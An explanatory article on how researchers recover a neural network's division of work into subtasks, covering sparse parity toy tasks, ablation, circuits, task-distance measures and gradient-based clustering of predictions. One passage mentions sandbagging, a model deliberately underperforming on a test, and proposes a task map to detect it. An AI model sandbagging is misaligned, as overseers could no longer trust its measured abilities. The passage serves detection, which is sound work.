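# Recovering how a neural network divides its work into subtasks, and what that is good for

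## What it means for a network to divide a task

A neural network may do a large job by using different parts of itself for different kinds of input. The way a trained model divides its behaviour into subtasks is called its task decomposition, and several research programmes try to recover it by examining the model. A task here is a kind of input-output behaviour, which researchers specify in practice with a dataset of examples.

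*A starting point for making sense of task structure*, a 2024 proposal for mapping how a model's tasks relate, describes three hoped-for uses of knowing how a network divides its work. Researchers could interpret a model one subtask at a time. Knowing which parts of the model will process an unfamiliar input might help them predict what the model will do with it. And if two capabilities rely on different parts, developers might be able to remove a dangerous one and leave a useful one intact.

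### The parts of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, then adds up the results together with a constant. In the simplest common design, it outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A neuron's output for a given network input is called its activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input.

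Training sets the weights. The loss is a number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, and its gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. A training program shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Developers don't write the algorithm a network learns. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that they design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

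Most language models are transformers, networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. They alternate between attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, blocks of ordinary neurons that process each token's position separately.

### A task with a known division

Nobody knows the true list of subtasks in a language model, so it is hard to check whether a method has found them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces multitask sparse parity, an artificial task whose subtasks are known, to illustrate the hypothesis that networks learn skills in indivisible units. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, divided into control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which subtask applies. The task bits can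 take any values. Each subtask uses its own small subset of the task bits, and the answer is the parity of that subset, which is 1 if an odd number of its bits are on and 0 if an even number are.

Take three control bits and six task bits. Let subtask 1 use task bits 1 and 4, subtask 2 use bits 2 and 5, and subtask 3 use bits 3 and 6. Suppose the input is 010 followed by 110101. The second control bit is on, so only task bits 2 and 5 matter. They are 1 and 0, one of them is on, and the answer is 1. The same six task bits can have a different answer under another control bit:

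| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values in 110101 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 2 and 5 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 3 and 6 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The original experiments were larger, with 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and three relevant bits per subtask. Some subtasks were far more common in the data than others. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single layer of 10 to 500 neurons between input and output. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks.

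### Two networks with the same answers

The small version is simple enough to solve by hand, and it has more than one solution. A hand-built network can start with six neurons that act as gates, one for each task bit. The gate for task bit 2 adds that bit to control bit 2 and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 only when both are on. The other gates work the same way, each using the control bit for its own subtask. On any legal input, the two relevant gates pass on their bits and the other four output 0.

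It remains to compute the parity of two bits, and a pair of neurons can do it. Let *s* be the sum of the gates that feed the pair. One neuron outputs *s* and its partner outputs max(0, *s* − 1). The network's answer is

*s* − 2 × max(0, *s* − 1),

which is 0 when neither bit is on, 1 when one is, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are.

One design, the separate network, has three such pairs. Each pair receives only the gates of one subtask, and the output adds the three results. The other design, the shared network, has a single pair that receives all six gates. On the input 010 110101, both compute *s* = 1 and answer 1. Both networks are right on all 192 legal inputs (three settings of the control bits times 64 settings of the task bits), so comparing their outputs on those inputs can't tell them apart.

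*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a similar pair of networks, neither built by hand. Both take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour, and both draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary gradient training on the finished image. Because pixel coordinates are the only inputs, the researchers could see each network's complete behaviour in one picture, and could display each hidden neuron's activity as a picture too. The evolved network came close to handling independent aspects of the image with separate parts. The gradient-trained network had split single concepts into redundant pieces and mixed them with unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are disorganised in the same way, but that is a conjecture from networks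 that each draw a single picture.

### Circuits, ablation and masks

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. In the separate network, the circuit for subtask 2 consists of two gates and a pair of parity neurons, and it shares no neurons with the circuits for the other subtasks. The shared network also has a four-neuron circuit for each subtask, but all three circuits contain the same pair of parity neurons.

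Ablation, which means switching off a part or replacing its value and seeing how the output changes, shows the difference between the two networks. If an experimenter sets the parity pair for subtask 2 to zero in the separate network, the network answers 0 to every input of that subtask, which is right half the time by chance, and it does no worse on subtasks 1 and 3. Setting the only pair in the shared network to zero ruins its performance on all three. Subtasks are entangled when they rely on the same parts, so that removing one subtask damages the other.

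A mask specifies which parts or weights of a network stay on. The mask for subtask 2 leaves on four of the twelve neurons in the separate network, or four of the eight in the shared network. In a trained network, the experimenter has to find the mask. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each task's output changed. The mask for each task kept roughly the quarter of the weights in each layer that affected its output most.

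Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, let training find the masks. They worked with small language models of Python code in which nearly all the weights were zero, attached a switch to every neuron and channel, and trained the switches to keep the loss on one narrow task low while leaving as few parts on as possible. For a part that was off they substituted its average activation over the training data. (Zero can be a strange value for the rest of a network to receive, and the damage may then come from the strangeness.)

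One of the circuits they found closes a string of text with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One detects a mark of either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across their tasks, ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance, and ablating only the circuit severely harmed it, which is good evidence that the circuits perform the tasks. In an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss, the circuits for the same tasks were about 16 times larger.

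### Unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from that data. For the two parity networks, an input with two control bits on is out of distribution. The original task doesn't define a right answer for such inputs, but *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extends the task to them by defining the answer as the parity of all the bits that the active subtasks select.

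By that rule, both hand-built networks make mistakes, but on different inputs. With control bits 1 and 2 on and task bits 110101, three of the four selected bits are on, so the answer should be 1. The separate network computes 0 for subtask 1 and 1 for subtask 2, adds them, and gets 1. The shared network has *s* = 3 and outputs 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. If the task bits are 110000 instead, two selected bits are on, one from each subtask, so the answer should be 0. The shared network gets this right, while the separate network adds 1 and 1 and outputs 2. Someone who knew the two circuits could have predicted these failures without running either network, but knowing only the 192 training answers would not have been enough.

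### The data's division and the model's

The data in multitask sparse parity divides into three subtasks whatever network learns it, but the division a model has learned depends on its weights. The shared network has learned something closer to one general parity operation with three ways of feeding inputs into it. Someone who looked only at the data would guess that the network used the separate design, which might be wrong.

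Trained networks sometimes match that guess. In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to square two unrelated numbers. After training, each neuron helped square one number, the other, or neither. The network was large for the task and training penalised large weights, both of which favoured this outcome.

Penalties of this kind can change how a network divides its work even when the data stay the same. The network that Shi, Ouyang and Qian profiled weight by weight had learned five calculations on the same pair of binary inputs, among them *a* + *b*, *ab* and *a*(*a* + *b*). When they trained it with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, each calculation came to have its own compact set of weights, mostly in the later layers, while the early layers remained shared. Without the penalty, the sets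 were large and spread out, and keeping only the set for one calculation did not fully preserve the network's ability to do it. On their index of how far a weight's importance is concentrated on a single calculation, the last hidden layer scored about 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one.

Neurons may also serve several purposes because a layer has limited space. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French", and superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Two features can share one dimension, for example, if one raises its value and the other lowers it. A decoder can recover both as long as they rarely occur together. When they do occur together, they partly cancel, which is a case of interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as two such features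 become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers them almost perfectly, while the best purely linear decoder still misses half the variation in each. Whole circuits can overlap too, and *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses the term circuit superposition for subnetworks that share weights.

Two computations can use distinct directions in a layer, each a weighted combination of many neurons, so that every neuron takes part in both. A neuron that responds to several things is therefore not proof of superposition or of entangled subtasks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for this in networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They compared two versions that differed in the function each neuron applies to its summed input, and focused on two tasks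 with nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. With the softplus function, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% with tanh.

Saha and colleagues then looked for a double dissociation, in which ablating one part of the network harms only one task and ablating another part harms only the other. On their index of how cleanly the tasks separate, ablating neurons scored 0.59 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. Ablating directions instead raised the tanh network's score to 0.37, or to 0.47 when the directions did not have to be at right angles to each other. The same methods scored roughly 0.7 in the softplus network, so the tanh network's tasks still separate less cleanly. But a researcher who had ablated only neurons would have concluded that they do not separate at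 all.

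## The 2024 proposal to map a model's task structure

Saha and colleagues got different answers about how far two tasks separate in one network depending on whether they ablated neurons or directions. In *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 February 2024, three researchers writing as Kaarel, RP and jake_mendel collected a dozen of the many other ways to measure what two tasks share. They call such a measure a task distance, meant to capture how little computation a model shares between two tasks or two inputs. They hope researchers could use enough of these distances to work out a model's whole task decomposition. The post contains no experiments, and they say they wrote it quickly.

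### Circuits and a classifier

The 2024 proposal describes a language model as a collection of simple circuits plus a classifier that selects which ones to run on a given input. Its example is indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Ben left the office, Ben gave the keys to", a model should continue with "Anna", the person who receives the keys. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of attention heads that does this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count this among the first nearly complete reverse-engineerings of a model's behaviour. If the 2024 proposal is right, though, another part of the model must first detect that the sentence calls for this circuit.

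The authors raise the objection to their own picture that a model may not need a classifier. All its circuits might run on every input, and those that did not apply would contribute nothing. In the hand-built parity networks, for example, all the gates run on every input, and nothing first identifies the subtask and then switches on a circuit.

They reply that Wang and colleagues' study can't count as evidence for this view, because its method could not have detected a classifier. The method replaced a part's activation with its average over a reference set of similar sentences. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for sentences that call for indirect object identification and 0 otherwise. Its average over the reference set is 1, so the replacement changes nothing and the neuron looks irrelevant. Using activations from other sentences in the same set would fail for the same reason. Gao and colleagues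 averaged over their general training data, where such a neuron would average close to 0, so their method could have detected it.

This reply removes one piece of evidence against a classifier but gives no evidence for one. The authors add that their proposal would still make sense, with some adjustment, if all the circuits did run all the time. A commenter on the post wondered whether there is a hard distinction between identifying a subtask and carrying it out. The parity networks have no such distinction, because the gate for task bit 2 checks the control bit and passes on the task bit in a single step.

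### Arranging tasks in a tree

The proposed map is a tree in which nearby tasks share more computation than distant ones. In the simplest version, which has a depth of 1, a classifier assigns each input to one task, and that task's own algorithm then processes it. The authors think this version is unlikely and expect tasks to share computation at several levels.

The proposal cites as motivation work by Saxe and colleagues on deep linear networks, whose neurons only scale and add their inputs. They showed that these networks learn the broad distinctions in hierarchical data (plant or animal) before the finer ones (bird or fish). Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, point out that mathematical theories of this process often cover only networks with linear layers. The work by Saxe and colleagues also concerns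 how a network comes to represent the items in its data, so it is a further assumption that a language model's tasks share computation in the same pattern.

The commenter doubted that a tree is the right shape in general but gave no counterexample. One of the proposal's toy tasks provides one. Suppose every task has two steps and each step has two versions, 0 and 1. Task 00 shares its first step with task 01, its second step with task 10, and neither step with task 11. A tree that groups 00 with 01 puts 10 too far from 00, and no other arrangement of branches gives all four tasks the right distances.

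Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any table of similarities. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) includes such a tree, based on how well the circuit for one language task performs another. The median score was 0.11 between two tasks that test grammar and 0.14 between two that test the use of language, against 0.01 and 0.05 for pairs with one task from each group. The researchers describe the difference as not great, so the evidence for the tree's two main branches is fairly weak.

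### What a map would be good for

Any correct explanation of a model's mechanism has to match how the model divides its work, so knowing that division would rule out some explanations. For example, if two tasks share most of their computation, researchers can reject an explanation that gives them unrelated circuits. A tree would also let researchers choose how finely to examine the model for a particular purpose. The authors say the decomposition would give access to "some ground truth", which seems too strong, since they also warn that any of their measures may fail to capture a reasonable kind of similarity.

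The authors also have a more ambitious hope. The hard part of modelling language may be learning which basic concepts to track and how they relate. If so, the decomposition would contain most of what is worth knowing, and researchers could understand how to build a similar algorithm without working out how a particular model implements each circuit. The authors don't expect a good measure of task similarity to achieve this alone, but they think it could help.

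Task distance might also serve as a unit for measuring generalisation. A model generalises when it applies what it knows about one task to another, for example from English poetry to French poetry. Researchers could measure how far a model can generalise, compare that distance with human performance, and perhaps extrapolate the trend to forecast when models will generalise as well as people. The results would depend on how many examples and how much extra training each learner received, which are hard to match between a person and a network.

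A map of entangled tasks would also show which combinations of capabilities are feasible. A developer might want a model that can help design vaccines but not biological weapons. That may be impossible if the two tasks are too similar (the proposal compares them to two paths that fork late). A map would show policymakers and engineers where they face such a trade-off. It could also help detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that failed at one task but did well on the tasks closest to it on the map would deserve suspicion.

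### Measuring distance through activations

The dozen measures fall into three families, based on activations, learning or weights. The simplest activation measure is the distance between a model's average middle-layer activations on examples of two tasks. Probe transfer is a more selective measure that uses a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, an experimenter might train a probe to tell true English sentences from false ones, then test it on Spanish sentences. If it still works, the model may be using the same concept of truth for both languages.

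Some models contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the distance between two inputs could be the fraction of routing choices that differ. A fourth measure uses steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The experimenter finds a vector that works on one task and checks whether it has a similar effect on a second task.

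All four can pick up activity that contributes little to the task. Nam and colleagues found such activity in a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals, where each of 36 kinds of feature counts as a task. They ablated combinations of the units that represent a task and calculated how much successful performance depended on each unit. A unit's importance correlated with its activation at 0.66, but many strongly active units had little importance. An activation distance would still count those units.

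### Measuring distance through learning

Measures in the second family ask whether learning one task helps with another. For fine-tuning transfer, an experimenter trains a model on task A, gives it a small set *b* of examples of task B, and tests it on B. A second copy gets the same amount of training, all of it on B. The distance is

*d*(A, B) = 1 − [*L*(B | ∅) − *L*(B | A, *b*)] / [*L*(B | ∅) − *L*(B | B, *b*)],

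where *L*(B | …) is the loss on B after the training listed behind the bar, and ∅ means no fine-tuning. Suppose the loss on B starts at 2.0, falls to 1.2 after training on A and *b*, and falls to 1.0 after training on B throughout. Training on A has delivered 0.8 of a possible improvement of 1.0, so the distance is 0.2.

The small set *b* lets the model connect what it learned from A with the new task, but it also lowers the loss by itself. If *b* alone brought the loss down to 1.7, a useless task A would still get a distance of 0.7. The distance from A to B can also differ from the distance from B to A. Most of the proposed measures are not mathematical metrics, and the authors expect the values to be meaningful only in comparison with one another. Fine-tuning transfer also seems a poor unit for measuring generalisation, because a model that generalises badly would make all tasks look far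 apart.

Some variants use examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Others remove task A from the original training data and measure how much worse the model does on task B. Influence overlap estimates how much each training example contributed to the model's outputs on each task, then checks whether the same examples mattered for both.

### Measuring distance through weights

Gradient similarity compares the gradients of the loss on two tasks. If θ is the angle between the gradients for A and B, the post's formula is

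*d*(A, B) = 1 − θ/π.

This is a measure of similarity, not distance, despite the label *d*. It falls from 1 for gradients that point the same way (θ = 0) to 0 for opposite gradients (θ = π). The corresponding distance is θ/π. The paper credits Michaud and colleagues' work on the quantization hypothesis with the idea of comparing gradients.

A related measure is how much a training step on one input changes the computation on another input. Another measure compares tasks by the smallest set of weights that accounts for most of the benefit of fine-tuning on each task.

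For ablation similarity, the experimenter ablates the model's parts one at a time and records the damage to task A in a list of numbers *v*<sub>A</sub>, and the damage to task B in *v*<sub>B</sub>. The distance is

*d*(A, B) = 1 − (*v*<sub>A</sub> · *v*<sub>B</sub>) / (‖*v*<sub>A</sub>‖ ‖*v*<sub>B</sub>‖).

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors, and dividing by it makes the result depend on the pattern of damage, not its overall size.

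For example, ablating each of a model's three parts in turn might damage task A by 0.9, 0.1 and 0, task B by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and task C by 0, 0.1 and 0.9. For A and B, the sum of products is 0.72 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.74 and the product of the lengths is about 0.752, which gives a distance of about 0.02. For A and C, the sum is 0.01 and the product of the lengths is 0.82, so the distance is about 0.99. A is close to B because both depend mostly on part 1, and far from C because C depends mostly on part 3.

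This measure can distinguish the two hand-built parity networks. Here, damage is the share of a subtask's answers that become wrong. In the separate network, no neuron matters to more than one subtask, so any two subtasks are at distance 1. In the shared network, ablating either of a subtask's gates makes half of that subtask's answers wrong. Ablating the neuron that outputs *s* makes three quarters of the answers wrong on every subtask, and ablating its partner makes a quarter wrong. The distance between any two subtasks is therefore about 0.44.

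### Datasets that don't match the model's tasks

All of this assumes the experimenter has chosen sensible tasks to compare. According to the proposal, a dataset chosen by a person may not form a natural unit for the model. The dataset might leave out inputs that the model treats the same way as those it includes, or combine inputs that the model treats very differently. The proposal describes such a mismatch as plausibly the default.

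In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (2024), Weber, Bruni and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model on each of 67 tests of English grammar, which linguists had grouped into broader phenomena. They then measured how each copy's performance on the other tests changed. In their largest model, with about 203 million weights, the average transfer between tests of determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books") was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain. The average between tests of binding, which governs words such as "herself", was 0.03. The model seems to have learned a separate solution for each binding test, although linguists treat binding as one phenomenon.

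The 2024 post therefore favors discovering tasks over choosing them in advance. Some of the distances, such as gradient similarity, work on individual inputs, so a researcher could calculate them for many pairs of inputs and then group the inputs into tasks with a clustering algorithm. Others, including probe transfer, need a whole dataset for each task and can't be used this way.

### Toy tasks with a known structure

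To find out what each distance measures, the authors suggest trying them all on artificial tasks whose relations are known. They start from multitask sparse parity, whose subtasks are independent of one another. Michaud and colleagues name that independence as one of its main limitations. The post describes four ways of relating the subtasks:

| How the subtasks are built | What makes two subtasks close |
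|---|---|
| Each is a sequence of small logical steps, and every step comes in two versions | Few steps differ |
| The same, but each choice leads to a new pair of options, which forms a tree | Many initial steps match before the branches part |
| Each computes two parities and checks whether both are 1 | They have one of the two sets of bits in common |
| Each computes the parity of one set of bits | The sets overlap heavily |

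The same labels mean different things in the first two designs. In the first, tasks 01101 and 01111 differ only in their fourth step. In the second, they share their first three steps and then branch, so their fifth steps may be different operations even though they have the same label.

The weak point is the assumption that a trained network will adopt the structure built into the data. In the small parity example, the three subtasks use sets of bits with no overlap, so they count as unrelated under the fourth design. Ablation distance would correctly show them as unrelated in the separate network and related in the shared one. If the distances in a trained network didn't match the structure of the data, an experimenter would need to know whether the distance was faulty or the network had found a different solution.

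Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found signs of such differences in a toy task close to the tree design. Each task combines the output of its parent in the tree with a parity of its own. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as their parents, the networks learned the parents first, which fits a solution that reuses the parents' results. When child tasks appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of the children first, and the loss curves fitted direct shortcuts better. The data had the same tree in both cases. Minniti and colleagues studied the order of learning and the effects of scale, but did not compare task distances.

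### Partial tests of the distances

No published study seems to have run the comparison that the post proposed, with its full range of distances on tasks of known structure. Weber and colleagues came closest by comparing three kinds of measurement on their grammar tests. In the largest model, fine-tuning transfer between two tasks had a correlation of 0.69 with the alignment of their gradients, but only 0.39 with the overlap between the sets of weights that each task would change most. Overlap may have done worse because two tasks can rely on the same weights but change them in opposite directions. Nobody knows the true relations between these tasks in the model, so the result shows which measures agree but not which are correct.

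Another problem with comparing gradients is that two tasks may have different gradients just because their inputs differ. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, tested this with models that predict the properties of molecules. Gradient similarity tracked the relations between properties well when the two tasks shared at least 40% of the molecules, and poorly below 30%. On synthetic tasks with relations they had designed, the correlation was 0.63. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a preprint by two authors at a high school, but the problem is plausible. Parity tasks would make it easy to control for, because the same task bits can appear with every control bit.

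Circuits can also share more parts without being better at each other's tasks. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports on circuits for editing strings of symbols. For most pairs of operations, the two circuits shared 20% to 30% of all the parts in either. The figure was 36% to 42% for reversing, swapping and shifting, which are similar operations, yet the circuits for these three did worse at other tasks than the other circuits did.

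Ablation results depend heavily on the size of the parts being ablated. Earlier researchers had found that indirect object identification and a task about the colours of objects shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, and took this as evidence of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani tested that inference on six tasks in five newer models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. When the parts were individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. An experimenter using the larger parts could easily conclude that addition and school science questions share most of their computation, when both may just need the same general-purpose blocks.

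The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani used two methods and measured the overlap between circuits on a scale from 0 to 1. When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

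## Grouping a language model's predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues had already used gradients to discover tasks in 2023. They sorted 10,000 of a small language model's predictions into groups that might each rely on one skill. They were testing a theory of scaling, the way a network's performance changes as it gets more parameters (weights) or more training data.

Average loss falls smoothly with scale, roughly in proportion to a fixed power of the number of parameters or examples (a power law). But particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly once a model is large enough. The theory is meant to explain both.

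### The quantization hypothesis

In this theory, a quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or a method of adding numbers, that a network has either learned or not. Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network's performance depends only on which quanta it has learned. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so well-trained networks should learn them in order of usefulness, and larger networks should learn more of them. They also suppose that how often predictions use each quantum follows a power law. Learning a new quantum then suddenly improves a few predictions, while the average loss over all predictions falls smoothly.

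To derive the scaling law, number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the share of predictions that use quantum *k*. The hypothesis is that

*p*<sub>k</sub> = *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall. The constant ζ(α+1) is the sum of *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> over all *k*, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1.

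Suppose each prediction uses exactly one quantum, and its loss is *b* before the network learns that quantum and *a* afterwards. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta has an average loss of

*L*<sub>n</sub> = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*<sub>n+1</sub> + *p*<sub>n+2</sub> + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that still lack their quantum. Replacing it with an integral from *n* to infinity gives

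*L*<sub>n</sub> ≈ *a* + (*b* − *a*) *n*<sup>−α</sup> / (α ζ(α+1)).

The loss above the floor *a* therefore falls as *n*<sup>−α</sup>. For example, if α = 1, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the most common quantum is used for 61% of predictions, the next for 15% and the third for 7%. The loss is about 0.058 with 10 quanta and 0.030 with 20, so doubling the number of quanta roughly halves it.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count *N*, and the loss above the floor falls as *N*<sup>−α</sup>. Suppose also that a network needs a fixed number τ of examples to learn each quantum. A training set of *D* examples contains *Dp*<sub>k</sub> that use quantum *k*, so the network learns quanta up to the *n* for which *Dp*<sub>n</sub> = τ. Then *n* is proportional to *D*<sup>1/(α+1)</sup>, and the loss falls as *D*<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>.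 With α = 1, doubling the number of quanta takes twice as many parameters and four times as much data.

These exponents are approximate even on tasks designed to satisfy the hypothesis. On multitask sparse parity with α = 0.4, the theory predicts that loss falls as a power of the number of training steps, with exponent 0.29. The measured exponent was about 0.45, because the networks learned many of the subtasks sooner than expected.

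### Clustering 10,000 predictions

Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Across the six smaller models they tested, loss fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.083. If α is 0.083, the frequencies of the quanta should fall as *k*<sup>−1.083</sup>.

The researchers looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model they tested, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings (the weights that convert tokens into activations and back). Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, starts with 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability of more than 90%. They chose tokens the model predicted well because it may have no mechanism to find for those it predicts badly, and because they suspected that easy tokens were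 more likely to depend on a single quantum. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text, because these were very common and had clustered badly in early tests.

For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers, then scaled it to length 1. The dot product of two such gradients is the cosine of the angle θ between them. They used this angle to calculate the gradient similarity, 1 − θ/π, which is 0.5 for gradients at right angles. The 2024 proposal later adopted the same measure.

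The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links between tokens. The algorithm uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of these links to give each token a short list of coordinates that place strongly linked tokens close together. It then groups tokens with nearby coordinates. The researcher has to choose the number of groups, and the published examples come from a run with 400.

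In most clusters, all the tokens were the same. When the researchers read through these clusters, they found that the model was usually predicting the token for one coherent reason, though not in every cluster. One exception to the single-token pattern is a cluster that consists of continuing a sequence of numbers, where the correct token is a different number each time.

They also applied the method to a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of the comma after opening phrases such as "One day". A more abstract cluster involved nouns already mentioned in the story, such as a letter that a character's mother was reading aloud.

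### The sizes of the clusters

If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the predicted power law, which is a straight line with a slope of −1.083 on a log-log plot of size against rank. Michaud and colleagues didn't know how many clusters to use, so they plotted curves for many numbers of clusters and measured the slope of the envelope around them. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at at least 0.2, so the measurement is compatible with the theory.

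A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 is compatible with a wide range of scaling rates. It corresponds to α between 0.04 and 0.44, so doubling a model's parameters would reduce its loss above the floor by anywhere from 3% to 26%. The method was also inaccurate on multitask sparse parity, where the researchers knew the true slope was −1.4 but the clusters gave about −1.1.

The choice of tokens is also a problem, because the sample includes only tokens with almost no loss, which contribute very little to the average loss that the theory is supposed to explain. Most of that average comes from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, which the sample excludes along with the copying cases. There is no strong reason to expect its cluster sizes to match how often the model uses each quantum in ordinary text.

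### Tokens that need several skills

The derivation and the clustering both assume that each prediction depends on only one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene, and they describe the assumption as "likely unrealistic" for the tokens they clustered. They also found evidence against it when they tracked the loss on individual tokens across models of increasing size. The loss on a few tokens fell abruptly at one size, but the loss on most fell at several sizes. If the hypothesis is right, most tokens must be polygenic, meaning that several quanta help predict them.

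The hypothesis is hard to refute because a sum of enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. The paper calls the idea that everything a model learns is discrete probably its riskiest assumption, and accepts that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Even the abrupt improvements could be noise, because there was only one training run for each model size.

If many tokens needed two quanta, many of the clusters could be common combinations of skills, and their sizes would depend on which skills tend to occur together. For example, predicting a closing quotation mark in a French novel might depend equally on a quantum for French punctuation and a quantum for matching quotation marks. If the two quanta use separate weights, the gradient for this token lies halfway between the gradients for tokens that need only one of them. Its similarity to each is 0.75, while the similarity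 between those two kinds of token is 0.5. The algorithm has to group the token with one kind or the other, or give the combination its own cluster. Thirty quanta can form 435 pairs, already more than the 400 clusters.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a possible way round this, which is to split the change in each example's loss during training into parts, one for each of a set of directions in which the weights moved. Researchers can then cluster the examples separately for each direction, so an example that benefited from several things the model learned can belong to several clusters. They still have to choose the directions, and a bad choice could mix skills together again.

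### Shared computation or shared outputs

Similar gradients could also have a less interesting cause than shared computation. Take a single weight matrix and a single position in the text. The gradient for that matrix is the product of two vectors: the activations *x* that enter the matrix, and an error signal δ that training sends back from the output. The cosine similarity between the gradients for two predictions is therefore

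cos(δ<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>2</sub>) × cos(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>).

The error signal starts at the output, where it depends on which token is correct. Two predictions of the same token in similar contexts can therefore have similar gradients for that reason alone. Michaud and colleagues left the gradients of the embeddings out of their comparison partly because those might contain more information about inputs and outputs than about internal computation. That helps, but the error signal still passes through the output embeddings before it reaches the other layers. The opposite mistake is possible too, because the gradients are at right angles whenever either the activations or the error signals are, even if both predictions use the same weights. (A transformer's full gradient combines many such terms, one for each matrix and position, so this is a simplified picture.)

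Most clusters predict a single token, which could be because similar outputs produce similar gradients or because most quanta serve a single token. The cluster for number sequences, which spans different tokens, is better evidence of shared computation, although the output embeddings of different numbers may be similar.

Multitask sparse parity is a partial control, because all its subtasks have the same two possible answers. Gradients were still more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, so they must reflect more than the output. But all the inputs of a subtask have the same control bit on, and the weights attached to that bit have nonzero gradients only for those inputs. This could produce some of the similarity even if the network otherwise used the same parts for every subtask. A more direct test would be to ablate the weights with the largest gradients for one cluster and check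 whether the model gets worse at that cluster and not at others. The 2023 paper doesn't include this test, and presents the clusters as examples of skills for others to study.

### Clustering by the response to small weight changes

A newer method compares how predictions respond to small changes in the trained weights. It uses a quantity called a susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced. Researchers sample many sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those that keep the overall loss low. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives the example of a change that might improve predictions of code and worsen predictions of poetry, with little effect on the overall loss. A token's susceptibility for an attention head measures how a quantity tied to that head varies together with the difference between the token's loss and the average loss. Each token therefore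 has a list of susceptibilities, one per head, and researchers group tokens with similar lists.

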